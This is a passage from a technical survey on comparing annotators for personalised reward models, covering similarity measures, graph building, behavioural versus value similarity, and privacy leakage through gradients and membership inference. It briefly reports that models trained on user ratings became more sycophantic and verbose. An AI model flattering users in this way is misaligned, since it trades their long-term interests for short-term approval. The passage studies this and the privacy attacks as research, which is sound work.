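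Cosine similarity corrects this by comparing only the directions of the two lists of weights:

$$\cos(\theta_i,\theta_j) = \frac{\theta_i\cdot\theta_j}{\|\theta_i\|\,\|\theta_j\|}$$

The first two annotators have a cosine of 1, and the second and third have a cosine of 0.6. In the idealised case where the differences between responses are spread evenly in every direction, the share of pairs that two linear models rank differently is the angle between their weights divided by 180°. A cosine of 0.6 is an angle of 53°, so the two models would disagree on 30% of pairs.

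Real data rarely come close to that case, so the cosine usually depends on arbitrary units. Dividing every response's religion score by ten multiplies the weights on religion by ten and changes no predictions, but the cosine between the second and third annotators falls from 0.6 to −0.92. Multiplying the scores by ten instead raises it to 0.995.

Neither measure can make up for comparisons that an annotator never made. Suppose that, in every training pair, the warmer response is also more religious by the same amount. Then only the sum of the weights on warmth and religiousness affects the predictions for these pairs. A model with weights of 1 and 0 fits the data as well as one with weights of 0 and 1, yet their cosine is 0. Their predictions would differ only on pairs unlike any in the data, such as a warm secular reply against a cold religious one. The gap between the models may reflect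 their starting weights rather than any difference between the annotators.

Large models add two more problems. First, small errors in many estimated weights can make similar annotators look different. With 768 features, if two annotators had identical true weight vectors of length 1 and each estimated weight were typically off by 0.1, the cosine between their estimated weights would be only about 0.12. Second, models that start from the same pre-trained network can look alike whatever their annotators prefer. If the starting parameters have length 100 and training moves two copies by 1 in opposite directions, at right angles to the starting parameters, the cosine between the models is 0.9998, while the cosine between the changes is −1. Comparing the changes is therefore more informative.

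Hartmann, Danoy and Bouvry (2025), in *FedPref*, studied clients that share several objectives but privately give them different weights, much as annotators may weigh the same values differently. Their measure compares the changes Δ layer by layer and keeps only a fraction R of the entries in each layer, those with the largest absolute values:

$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\cos\big(\text{top}_R(\Delta_i^{l}),\,\text{top}_R(\Delta_j^{l})\big)$$

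where L is the number of layers. With the best R for each task, this improved the clients' rewards over plain cosine by between 2.6% and 49% on four of five simulated control tasks. The results varied a lot between runs, so choosing the best R afterwards probably exaggerates the gains.

The cosine between two models' changes also depends on the reference point from which the changes are measured. If that point is midway between the two models, the cosine is −1 however close they are. Hartmann and colleagues use the average of the cluster's models after the previous round. They found that refusing to combine models with negative cosines reduced rewards, and they attribute this partly to their choice of reference point.

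### Comparing predictions

Another approach is to test one annotator's model on another's choices. *Towards Effective Clustered Federated Learning* (2022) defines the similarity of annotator j to annotator i as 1/Lᵢ(θⱼ), the inverse of the loss of j's model on i's data. Listo Zec, Hagander and colleagues (2024), in *On the effects of similarity metrics in decentralized deep learning*, instead test i's model on j's data.

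The difference matters when annotators choose neighbours. Even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.20 on someone who picks their preferred response 95% of the time, and 0.67 on someone who does so 60% of the time. The reversed version therefore makes noisy annotators look unlike everyone, including people with the same priorities. In the original version, annotator i's noise affects every candidate neighbour's score, so it is less likely to change how the candidates rank.

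Developers can also compare two reward models on a public set of probe items Q. Their agreement is the share of pairs that both models rank the same way:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(a,b)\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[(r_i(a)-r_i(b))(r_j(a)-r_j(b)) > 0\big]$$

Probes solve the overlap problem, because a model can predict its annotator's preferences on thousands of pairs the annotator never saw. They also make hidden units and arbitrary scales irrelevant. But they measure agreement between the models, which can differ from agreement between the annotators. If each model predicts its annotator correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the models of two annotators with identical preferences agree on only 58% of probes (0.7² + 0.3²), while those of two annotators with opposite preferences agree on 42%. Models built on the same pre-trained network may also share errors, such as a bias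 towards long answers, which would make their annotators look more alike.

A V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Personalized Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Environments*, combine outputs f with parameters:

$$S_{ij} = \delta\max\big(0,\cos(f_i,f_j)\big) + (1-\delta)\max\big(0,\cos(\theta_i,\theta_j)\big)$$

where δ sets the balance between them. They argue that outputs can reveal similar behaviour in models with different parameters, while parameters help early in training, when outputs are noisy. The formula would need changes for reward models. It gives opposite annotators the same score of 0 as unrelated ones. Adding a constant to all the rewards also changes the cosine, although it changes no preference. If two models score a pair of responses (1, −1) and (−1, 1), their cosine is −1, but adding 10 to every score raises it to 0.98. Using the difference between each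 pair's rewards avoids this.

Developers usually compare learned embeddings by cosine. In CoPL, the predicted score of a response is the product of the user's embedding eᵤ and the response's embedding eᵣ. Doubling one coordinate for every user and halving it for every response leaves all predictions unchanged but alters the cosines between users, as changing the units of religious content did. For a new user, Choi and colleagues instead measure how well an existing user's predicted scores explain the new user's choices:

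$$\sum_{(a\succ b)}\log\sigma\big(e_u\cdot e_a - e_u\cdot e_b\big)$$

where the sum covers the new user's comparisons. As when assigning someone to a cluster, this compares how probable the choices are under each candidate.

### Tests of the measures against each other

Listo Zec and colleagues compared four similarity measures in networks of 52 to 100 clients. Each client used the scores to choose which peers' models to merge with its own. In the artificial task, three groups of clients learned different rules for the same kind of input, so their answers conflicted. In the other tasks, clients learned to recognise images, and the groups saw different classes. The table gives the average error for the artificial task and the accuracy in per cent for the others.

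| How clients chose peers | Conflicting rules (error) | Images, five groups | Images, two groups | Images, pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of parameter changes | 10.3 | 86.2 | 58.8 | 53.9 |
| Cosine of parameters | 10.3 | 85.9 | 59.1 | 54.5 |
| Inverse distance | 21.1 | 84.0 | 59.4 | 55.5 |
| Inverse loss | 31.7 | 84.9 | 61.6 | 54.2 |
| At random | 1,495 | 82.7 | 59.7 | 54.9 |
| No peers (trained alone) | 30.3 | 77.1 | 37.8 | 29.5 |
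| True groups known | 9.4 | 87.4 | 62.3 | 56.4 |

The task with conflicting rules most closely resembles annotators with conflicting values. On that task, both cosine measures did almost as well as using the true groups, while inverse loss did slightly worse than training alone. Weighting the merged models by similarity, rather than by amount of data, cut the error to 14.8 for inverse loss and 10.9 for distance. But every client in a group had exactly the same rule, and human preferences are much less uniform.

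When the clients started from a pre-trained model, they all looked alike under three of the measures, and only distance did better than choosing peers at random, by less than a percentage point. Reward models may have the same problem, since they usually start from a pre-trained language model.

Listo Zec and colleagues suggest that cosine does well partly because it is less affected when networks have the same units in a different order. This explanation is doubtful. Reordering a model's parameters does not change the length of its parameter vector, so any reordering that lowers the cosine also increases the distance.

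Other comparisons give different rankings. In *Novel clustered federated learning based on local loss* (2024), which used images of handwriting, clustering by loss or parameter distance gave about 98% accuracy and clustering by the cosine of gradients about 95%. *Opinion Dynamics-based Coalition Formation for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous IoT Systems* (El Hanjri, Abouaomar and colleagues, 2026) predicted households' water use and found a lower average error with cosine than with distance, at 4.78 against 6.65 with a fixed number of groups and 3.53 against 4.16 when the number could vary.

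The second of those results does not show that cosine is better. In that version, the researchers rescaled the parameters to length 1 before measuring distance, and for such vectors

$$\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|^2 = 2\big(1-\cos(\theta_i,\theta_j)\big)$$

so the two measures rank every pair identically. A maximum distance of 0.5 is the same rule as a minimum cosine of 0.875. The difference in error must come from the thresholds or from variation between runs.

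### Turning scores into a graph

The simplest graph links each annotator to the k others with the highest scores. Everyone then has neighbours, even a dissenter whom nobody resembles, who may be harmed by links to the wrong people. This method also tends to select people who agreed by chance. If an annotator shared ten items with each of 999 others and everyone chose at random, about 11 of them would still agree with that annotator on at least nine items. Someone may also be among your nearest neighbours when you are not among theirs. The similarity-graph objective requires symmetric weights, so the developer must decide whether one direction is enough for a link.

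A threshold links only pairs whose similarity score is high enough, so it can leave unusual annotators unlinked. This protects them from harmful links, but they get no help from other annotators. The threshold also largely determines how many groups form. When El Hanjri and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, almost all the households formed one group. At 0.75 they formed two large groups, and at 0.9 several smaller ones. A few households were left alone at each threshold.

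Listo Zec and colleagues instead turn scores into probabilities of contacting each peer, using a softmax:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\tau s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\tau s_{ik}}}$$

A peer with a score of 0.95 is 1.05 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.90 when τ = 1, and 4.5 times as likely when τ = 30. The graph depends heavily on τ when scores are close together, as cosines between models often are. The best value of τ varied between tasks and similarity measures.

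### When the graph changes the scores

Many methods re-estimate the link weights during training. As with learning the graph and the models together, this can reinforce an early mistake, and using cosine does not prevent it. For example, the two annotators with weights of (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) start with a cosine of 0.6. Under the simplified loss used earlier, a link of weight 1 with γ = 1 shrinks their difference to a third, giving (1, 0.17) and (1, −0.17). Their cosine is now 0.95, although neither annotator has made another choice. The pair would therefore pass a threshold of 0.9 that would have ruled out the link at the start.

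The same effect can join people who were too different to be linked. El Hanjri and colleagues form groups by repeatedly moving each client's position to the average of all positions within a set range of it. Suppose three annotators are at 0, 1 and 2 and the range is 1. After one step they are at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. All three are now within range of one another, so the next step moves them all to 1. The annotators who started at 0 and 2 end up in one group because of the annotator between them.

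Some methods make similarity an explicit goal. *Data-Driven Laplacian-Constrained Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) describes an earlier method that infers a graph during training and uses it to increase the cosine similarity of strongly linked clients, so a high cosine similarity at the end is partly a result of the training objective. A stable graph may also be wrong. In *Decentralized Personalized Federated Learning* (2024), the graph grew sparser during training and hardly changed after round 60. This could be because clients had found the right partners or because linked models had become alike. Wan and Vlaski point out that graphs learned together with the models may be useful without recovering the true relations between tasks.

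Wrong links can also make similar annotators look different. Listo Zec and colleagues found that merging with the wrong peers made clients' models worse, which made the loss less reliable for choosing the next peers.

One remedy is to measure similarity before any models influence each other, as Wan and Vlaski do. In *FedDAG* (2026), clients train alone for two rounds of ten steps each and then send a few coordinates of their gradients to a server, which compares them. However, annotators with few comparisons have the noisiest models at this stage.

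Another remedy is to start both annotators from the same parameters and compare the directions in which each annotator's data moves those parameters. *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) does this with a shared model. The result still depends on the starting point. In the earlier example with ideals of +1 and −1, the annotators' corrections to a shared model at 0 point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. At 3, both annotators want a lower value and the cosine is 1. The method therefore works best once joint training has nearly settled on a compromise, though the paper reports that changes accumulated over several passes through the data separate clients earlier than single gradients do. *Scalable Decentralized Algorithms for Online Personalized Mean Estimation* (2024) applies the idea without a server by keeping an extra model for each link, which the annotators at both ends train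 from the same starting point.

A developer can also check a link by testing whether a neighbour's model, trained alone, predicts choices the annotator held back. Neither model has learned from those choices, so the link cannot inflate the result. But an estimate from ten held-back choices would be as imprecise as one from ten shared items.

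## Does measured similarity mean shared values?

Suppose one annotator cares only about honesty and another only about brevity. If the more honest response is also the shorter one in 90% of the pairs they judge, they make the same choice 90% of the time. Their kappa is about 0.8, high enough for a strong link in most similarity graphs. But they disagree on every pair where the more honest response is longer. They have behavioural similarity (agreement in what they choose) without value similarity (agreement in what they care about and how they weigh it).

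A small sample can easily miss this. The two annotators have a 35% chance of agreeing on every item if they share only ten. If honesty and brevity conflicted in only 1% of pairs, the annotators would need about 300 shared items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one conflict.

People with the same values can also choose differently. Two annotators who both want to prevent harm may pick opposite answers because they disagree about whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy. One may also read the instructions differently, or be tired at the end of a long session.

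People do not always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had first called it slightly better. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the overall figure runs from about 57% to 77%.

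This inconsistency makes shared values hard to detect. If people pick their preferred response 80% of the time, they repeat a choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), as in that experiment. Two people with identical values would also agree 68% of the time. With the same amount of noise, the honesty and brevity annotators would agree 64% of the time. A developer would need about 2,700 shared items for each pair of annotators to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. On items where honesty and brevity conflict, however, people with identical values would agree 68% of the time and the honesty and brevity annotators 32%, so about 27 items would be enough.

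### What ordinary comparisons measure

Most preference datasets contain few items designed to separate values. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues distinguished ten causes of disagreement, and length was the most common. The table gives the share of divided pairs in which each cause played a part, alone or with others.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
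| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Whether a request is safe to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model is able to answer | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual and other errors | 14% | 24% |

The rows on safety and refusals are the most likely to involve conflicting values, but HelpSteer2 has few of them. Similarity scores calculated from such data would mostly reflect tastes in length and presentation. The scores may help decide how long an answer should be. But a link in a similarity graph usually affects the whole reward model, so linking two annotators because they both like bullet points would also make their models more similar on religion.

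The classification is limited because the researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and responses rather than asking the annotators. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 more pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A preference for a longer answer could also reflect a value, such as wanting people to have all the facts before they decide.

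Nearly equal scores from a reward model don't reliably identify the pairs that divide annotators. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model showed a smaller gap on a sharply divided pair than on one where annotators agreed. Guessing would achieve 50%. Reward models that give each response a single score achieved between 40% and 49%, even when trained on every annotator's judgement instead of the majority's. A model that predicted both an average score and its spread achieved 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. Another version, which predicted the probability of each possible rating, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. Even the best of these would miss many conflicts, so a developer who wants items that separate values probably has to write them.

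### Do members of the same group judge alike?

Demographic groups differ on average. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant read five responses to prompts about gender and rated them on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

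These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they most likely describe changes in odds. If half of White participants gave a response a high rating for emotional awareness, 44% higher odds would mean that 59% of Black participants did so. The two groups' ratings would still overlap heavily. The attributes that predicted ratings also varied by question. Gender predicted ratings of toxicity but not of helpfulness, and political orientation predicted neither.

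Members of the same group often disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Linking two people because both are conservative would therefore often connect people who judge the same response differently.

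The researchers also found some disagreement on 85.3% of items, but this is weak evidence about values because they counted any difference on a five-point scale and each item had about three raters. If three people shared a view of each response, but each gave the typical rating 60% of the time and one of the two neighbouring ratings otherwise, they would still differ on 77% of items. A more informative result is that 20.8% of the responses rated as emotionally aware were also rated as toxic. Two annotators could see both qualities in a response but weigh those qualities differently and so prefer different answers, which a single overall choice would not reveal.

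The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) tests whether group membership helps to predict individual judgements of toxic content. Adding components to the model for annotators who shared an attribute did not significantly improve its predictions.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variation in people's judgements their personal characteristics explain. Across ten sets of ratings, on subjects such as toxicity, politeness and irony, these characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation. The highest figure came from a dataset that recorded attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. By contrast, similar information explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted for president in 2012. Their method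 assumes each characteristic has a separate, additive effect, so it could miss combinations that matter. Still, the contrast suggests that demographics are useful mainly where opinions already divide along group lines.

The most direct test of demographic similarity is whether it helps predict a new person's judgements. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text and the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and an annotator ID. For annotators the model had already seen, demographics improved predictions a little and the ID improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For new annotators, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

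The small gain for familiar annotators was also misleading. It came mainly from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the dataset, so the model could use that combination to identify them. A developer who tested a demographic graph only on familiar annotators could mistake what the model had learned about individuals for an effect of shared demographics.

Richer personal information sometimes helps more. In *iNews* (2025), the content of news stories explained 13.1% of the variation in how strongly readers reacted emotionally. Adding many personal variables raised this to 28.6%, close to the 31.7% explained when the model was given each reader's identity. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), demographics alone reduced the error in predicting individual ratings by 10%, and demographics with survey answers reduced it by 22%. Adding a number identifying each annotator made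 these predictions worse, contrary to what Orlikowski and colleagues found in *Beyond Demographics*. One possible reason is that an identifier helps only when each person has supplied enough ratings to learn from. Annotators in *Beyond Demographics* each supplied between about 40 and 350.

### Inferring values from past ratings

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, used a language model to describe in words the values that might explain some of a person's ratings. They then trained a second model to predict the person's remaining ratings from this description, called a value profile. On six datasets, they measured how much value profiles, demographics and the raw list of past ratings each reduced the average log-loss on ratings the model had not seen.

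Past ratings were the most informative. On the four large datasets, profiles written by the strongest model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, kept over 70% of the useful information in the ratings. Demographics generally added little, except on OpinionQA, a survey of American political opinion, where political affiliation was a good predictor.

The researchers also sorted raters into clusters, each with its own profile. On OpinionQA, one cluster consisted mostly of liberals and another almost entirely of conservatives, although the method had no access to their politics. On DICES, in which 160 people judged whether chatbot conversations were safe, dividing raters into two clusters kept 60% of the useful information. One cluster had a high tolerance for offensive language and the other was sensitive to possible harm. With four clusters, demographic groups were spread almost evenly across them. A graph based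 on demographics would therefore have missed the main division between these raters.

A profile that predicts a person's ratings well may still not describe what they value. If a language model is given only items where the honest response is also the shorter one, it can write "values honesty" or "values brevity" and predict those items equally well. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values can fit the same ratings, and that the model may choose between them arbitrarily. To check whether the profiles changed predictions as a reader would expect, they asked Gemini to match pairs of profiles with pairs of predictions, and it succeeded 80% to 96% of the time. This shows that the wording of a profile affects the predictions sensibly, but it does not show that the rater would recognise the profile as their own. They leave that question to future work.

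The cluster descriptions for the value-laden PRISM conversations included "Appreciates simplicity" and "Appreciates nuanced and comprehensive answers", which sound more like tastes in style than moral or political outlooks. This dataset was one of the two smallest in the study, so its clusters are less certain than those for DICES.

### Asking people for their reasons

A developer can instead ask annotators what lies behind their choices. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people to judge whether a character in a simple orchard game behaved respectfully. The character could pick apples, collect rubbish and enter other characters' orchards. Each participant went through a dialogue before labelling 50 scenarios:

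1. The participant commented on several examples of the character's behaviour.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5, guessed which features had influenced the participant's judgements and suggested others to consider.
3. The participant explained why each feature did or did not matter, and could revise their definition of respect.
4. The participant judged a further example about which the model was uncertain.

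The language model then used the whole conversation to predict the participant's judgements of other scenarios.

The participants meant very different things by "respect". Between them they used 12 features. One person considered only whether the character stayed in its own part of the orchard, while three others each used seven features. Only one pair of participants used exactly the same set. On average, the features two people shared made up 36% of all the features either used. Agreement on the labels was also limited, with a kappa of 0.336. Blair and colleagues report both figures only for the group as a whole, so we can't tell whether pairs who gave similar reasons also chose alike, which we would need to know to judge how well behaviour reveals values.

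This result suggests that similar answers on a values questionnaire may not mean shared values. Two people who both rate respect as very important would look similar, even if one means staying off other people's land and the other means clearing up rubbish.

The reflective dialogue raised prediction accuracy to 68%, from 59% when people only explained their choices. Both figures are adjusted for the unequal numbers of respectful and disrespectful scenarios. In a second experiment, nine people judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car had to harm one group or another, and accuracy rose from 53% to 65%. With so few participants, the 95% interval for this gain was wide, from 4 to 27 percentage points.

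Participants also agreed more in the car dilemmas than in the orchard game. In the orchard game, small neural networks each trained on one participant's labels reached 59% accuracy, while one trained on everybody's labels reached 48%, no better than guessing. In the car dilemmas, one type of network did about as well with pooled labels as with individual ones, and another type did better with pooled labels. Whether one person's judgements can stand in for another's therefore depends on the subject as well as the people.

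However, asking annotators for their reasons can change those reasons. Several participants revised their idea of respect after seeing an unexpected example or one of the model's suggestions. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because people often form preferences by reflecting on them. But if the same model suggests the same features to everyone, it could also make annotators' stated values more alike.

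The orchard experiment also casts doubt on whether people mean the same thing by each value, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume when they ask about each one separately. But their method includes a check, called coherence, that measures how often the learned meaning of a value matches each person's answers about it. A developer could take low coherence for "respect" as a sign that people were using the word differently.

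The method also needs many answers. In one test, simulated drivers weighed three values, and each supplied 400 comparisons, 100 for each value and 100 overall, before the algorithm asked any further questions. In some runs, two learned sets of weights represented different preferences but led to the same behaviour. As in the honesty and brevity problem, an observer who saw only the behaviour could not have told them apart.

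### When behavioural similarity is enough

A developer who wants to predict ordinary choices may not need to know why people make them. Sorensen and colleagues found that past ratings predicted new ones better than value profiles or demographics did, and *Beyond Demographics* found that the best predictor was which annotator gave a rating. Behaviour also reflects tastes and habits that people might not mention if asked about their values.

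The honesty and brevity annotators could benefit from a link for the same reason. Suppose they shared a reward model that weighted the two values equally. If their choices contained no noise, it would predict both annotators' choices correctly on the 90% of pairs where honesty and brevity favour the same response. On the other 10% it would rate the two responses equally, so picking at random would bring its overall accuracy to 95%. If each annotator had made only a few comparisons, the shared model might well predict their choices better than a separate model for each.

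The gains from using an individual's behaviour can be small, though. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a language model that predicts an evaluator's judgements after seeing examples of their earlier ones. On average, the examples improved its scores by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 points for helpfulness. For most evaluators, their own examples helped more than someone else's, so the model was learning something specific to the individual.

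The largest test with real people also found little benefit from individual data. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated responses for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each held conversations with four models without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B
- a version of Llama that received a description of the participant in its prompt
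- a version trained on everyone's PRISM ratings pooled together
- a version trained on the same ratings, with additional parameters for each participant

Participants preferred both models trained on PRISM ratings to the other two. The personalised model was only marginally better than the pooled one, even though two of the four conversation topics were the participant's own values and a controversial subject. Possible reasons are that people had supplied only about 46 ratings each, that their preferences had changed in two years, and that many want similar things from a chatbot even when they disagree about politics.

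Training on ratings also made the models more sycophantic, more verbose and more inclined to form relationships with users. Kirk and colleagues worry that people reward these traits in short tests although the traits may harm them in the long run. Two annotators who both enjoy flattery would have high behavioural similarity, but if asked, both might say they want an honest assistant. Participants in the same experiment viewed systems that ask for their preferences more favourably than systems that infer them from demographics or past conversations.

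Behavioural similarity becomes less useful when the items change. If honesty and brevity conflict in half of the pairs on a new topic, the two annotators' agreement falls from 90% to 50%, and the shared model's accuracy falls from 95% to 75%. A new language model that tends to put its honest caveats in long paragraphs would have the same effect, even on uncontroversial topics.

Conflicts can also matter a lot even when they are rare. Suppose the pairs on which honesty and brevity conflict are mostly questions about medicine and money, where a wrong prediction does 20 times as much harm as usual. These pairs make up 10% of the total but 69% of the potential harm. Weighted by harm, the shared model's error is 34% rather than 5%. A developer who tested the model on a random sample of comparisons and counted every mistake equally would measure an error of only about 5%.

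### Why simulated annotators cannot settle the question

Many methods for personalised reward models look successful because their annotators were computer programs. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on pluralistic reward models relied on disagreements whose features and frequencies the researchers had chosen. Kirk and colleagues similarly complain that researchers usually test personalised language models on simulated users.

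In a typical simulation, a researcher gives each annotator a fixed set of weights, such as 0.7 for positivity and 0.3 for brevity, and calculates their choices from those weights, perhaps with random errors. All the simulated annotators interpret positivity the same way and have the same factual beliefs. If the items vary enough to separate the weights, annotators who choose alike must have similar weights. The simulation therefore can't test whether similar choices reflect similar values, because that link is built into it.

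Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated 15 firefighters and 28 drivers, each of whom added up several values with personal weights, and fitted a model of the same form. The learned groups reproduced about 97% of the firefighters' overall preferences on new comparisons and about 91% of the drivers'. These results show that the algorithm can recover value systems that have the assumed form, but they provide no evidence about how often human choices have that form.

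Replacing the weights with a role-playing language model does not solve the problem. Kirk and colleagues repeated their whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant from that person's profile. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real ones, but GPT-4o predicted individual judgements much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. The simulated users were also far more alike than the real people, brought up different subjects from them, and were more influenced by a response's position on the screen. A test that used simulated users could get the average right but be wrong about which people resemble each other.

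Even simulations fitted to real ratings reproduce disagreement only roughly. Sorensen and colleagues used value profiles to predict which items would divide raters. Their predictions explained less than 20% of the variation in actual agreement, partly because about five people or fewer had rated each item.

A simulation could at least test whether a similarity measure easily matches annotators who have different values. A researcher could create some annotators who value honesty and others who value brevity, make the more honest response also the shorter one in 90% of the training pairs, and give some annotators mistaken beliefs about which responses are honest. A measure that matched the wrong annotators in the simulation would be unlikely to do better with real people.

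### A test that would decide

The question needs an experiment with real annotators, in which different similarity graphs compete to predict choices between conflicting values. None of the studies described above ran this comparison. It could work as follows:

1. Each annotator makes ordinary comparisons, provides demographic details and explains what they value, including what they mean by words such as "respect". Half give the explanation before making their comparisons and half afterwards, in case reflection changes their choices.
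2. The researchers write pairs of responses that set one value against another, such as an honest but long answer against a short but misleading one. They keep other features, such as formatting, the same.
3. A separate group of raters checks which response in each pair better serves each value. The researchers must not select pairs by whether the annotators disagreed about them, because that would favour the graph based on behaviour.
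4. The researchers build one graph from the ordinary comparisons, one from demographics and one from stated values, all with the same number of links and the same set of weights. They make a fourth by randomly reassigning the annotators' positions in the behavioural graph.
5. They train a set of linked reward models on each graph, using the same ordinary comparisons, and choose the best coupling strength for each graph on some of the conflict pairs.
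6. They test all the models on the remaining conflict pairs.

The shuffled graph is an essential control because linking reward models reduces noise even when the links are random. A graph may therefore beat separate training even if its choice of neighbours doesn't help. If the behavioural graph beats its shuffled version, the difference must come from who is linked to whom. The researchers would need to repeat the shuffle several times, because one random graph might happen to link similar people.

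Annotators should also judge some of the conflict pairs again a few days later, to show how predictable their choices are. If they repeat only 68% of their choices, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, even a model that always predicted the response they usually favour would be right only about 80% of the time. A graph that raised accuracy from 70% to 75% would then achieve half of the possible improvement.

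The experiment would not need to be enormous. If the models from two graphs make different predictions for a fifth of the judgements, and the judgements are independent, about 625 judgements would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy. Judgements by the same person are correlated, so a real experiment would need more, but 200 annotators judging 20 conflict pairs each would provide 4,000. The researchers should report results for each annotator as well as the average, because the average can hide harm to dissenters.

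If the behavioural graph did as well as the one based on stated values, developers could reasonably use past choices as a substitute for asking. If it did better than its shuffled version on ordinary comparisons but not on the conflict pairs, it would be measuring shared tastes rather than shared values. If the stated-values graph clearly did better, that would justify the extra work of collecting stated values. If the shuffled graph did as well as all the others, developers could stop measuring similarity and pull everyone's reward model towards the average.

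## What do the exchanged messages reveal about an annotator?

Even if raw feedback stays on an annotator's device, a recipient can sometimes infer the annotator's choices from the messages the device sends. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, point out that prompts and responses are often public or written by a language model, so the sensitive part is which response someone preferred. On a political or ethical question, that choice could expose a person's beliefs and lead to harassment or discrimination at work.

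### What a recipient can infer

Gradients can give away individual choices. Suppose an annotator trains a linear reward model on one comparison. Let x be the difference between the features of responses A and B, and p the probability the model gives to A. The gradient is

$$-(1-p)\,x \ \text{ if the annotator picks } A, \qquad p\,x \ \text{ if they pick } B$$

These vectors point in opposite directions, so anyone who knows the two responses can tell which one the annotator picked. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern for DPO, where reversing a choice changes the gradient only along a direction that the text determines.

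Adding several gradients together may not hide the choices. If a client sends the sum for 50 comparisons and the model has 768 features, the recipient has 768 equations for 50 unknown choices and can usually solve for all of them. To do this, the recipient must know which pairs the client judged, as a server would if it had proposed them. The calculation is harder when the client takes several training steps before sending anything.

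Parameters reveal the same information to anyone who knows where training started. If a client's reward gap between A and B starts at 0.2 and the client takes one step of size 0.1 on one comparison, it sends 0.245 if the annotator chose A and 0.145 if the annotator chose B. A finished personal reward model reveals much more, because the recipient can use it to score new responses about abortion, immigration or religion. Some of its predictions will be wrong, especially on subjects the annotator never judged, but an employer or a government might act on them anyway.

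Sending only scores keeps the reward model on the device, but the server can still work out the model because it chooses which responses to have scored. In the earlier example, response A scored 0.5 for warmth and 2 for religion, and response B scored 1 and 0. An annotator who values A at 1.5 and B at 1 must give warmth a weight of 1 and religion a weight of 0.5. Two scores therefore reveal the whole reward model, and with K reward bases, scores for K well-chosen responses are enough. Even a single loss value can reveal a choice, because a client with only one comparison reports a lower loss if the annotator chose the response that the model scores higher.

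Scores for a whole country are less sensitive than scores for one person. But *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) warns that training language models on preferences from the World Values Survey can create privacy risks even though the respondents are anonymous.

A similarity weight reveals whom an annotator resembles. Suppose that 10% of annotators belong to a religious minority, and 70% of the people linked to its members also belong to it. Someone who knows that one annotator is a member can then infer that each of that annotator's neighbours has a 70% chance of being one too, rather than 10%. Encrypting the messages doesn't prevent this if an observer can see who exchanges them. In PEPPER, the recommender system by Belal and colleagues, each user keeps as neighbours the peers whose models have worked well on that user's data. These peers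 tend to have similar tastes, so the list of neighbours is itself personal information. Belal and colleagues assume that no user is curious or malicious.

### What a finished language model gives away

Someone who never sees the messages may still learn about the comparisons from the finished language model. Membership inference attacks test whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tried this on preference comparisons. For each response, they divided the trained model's probability by that of a reference model, usually the same model before preference training. If this ratio was much higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one, the comparison had probably been used in training.

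The table shows the probability that the attack gave a comparison from the training data a higher score than one from outside it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Each cell lists the result for DPO first, then for PPO with a separate reward model.

| Model | Stack Exchange answers | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.90 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.69 / 0.52 |
| Open-LLaMA 7B | 0.91 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
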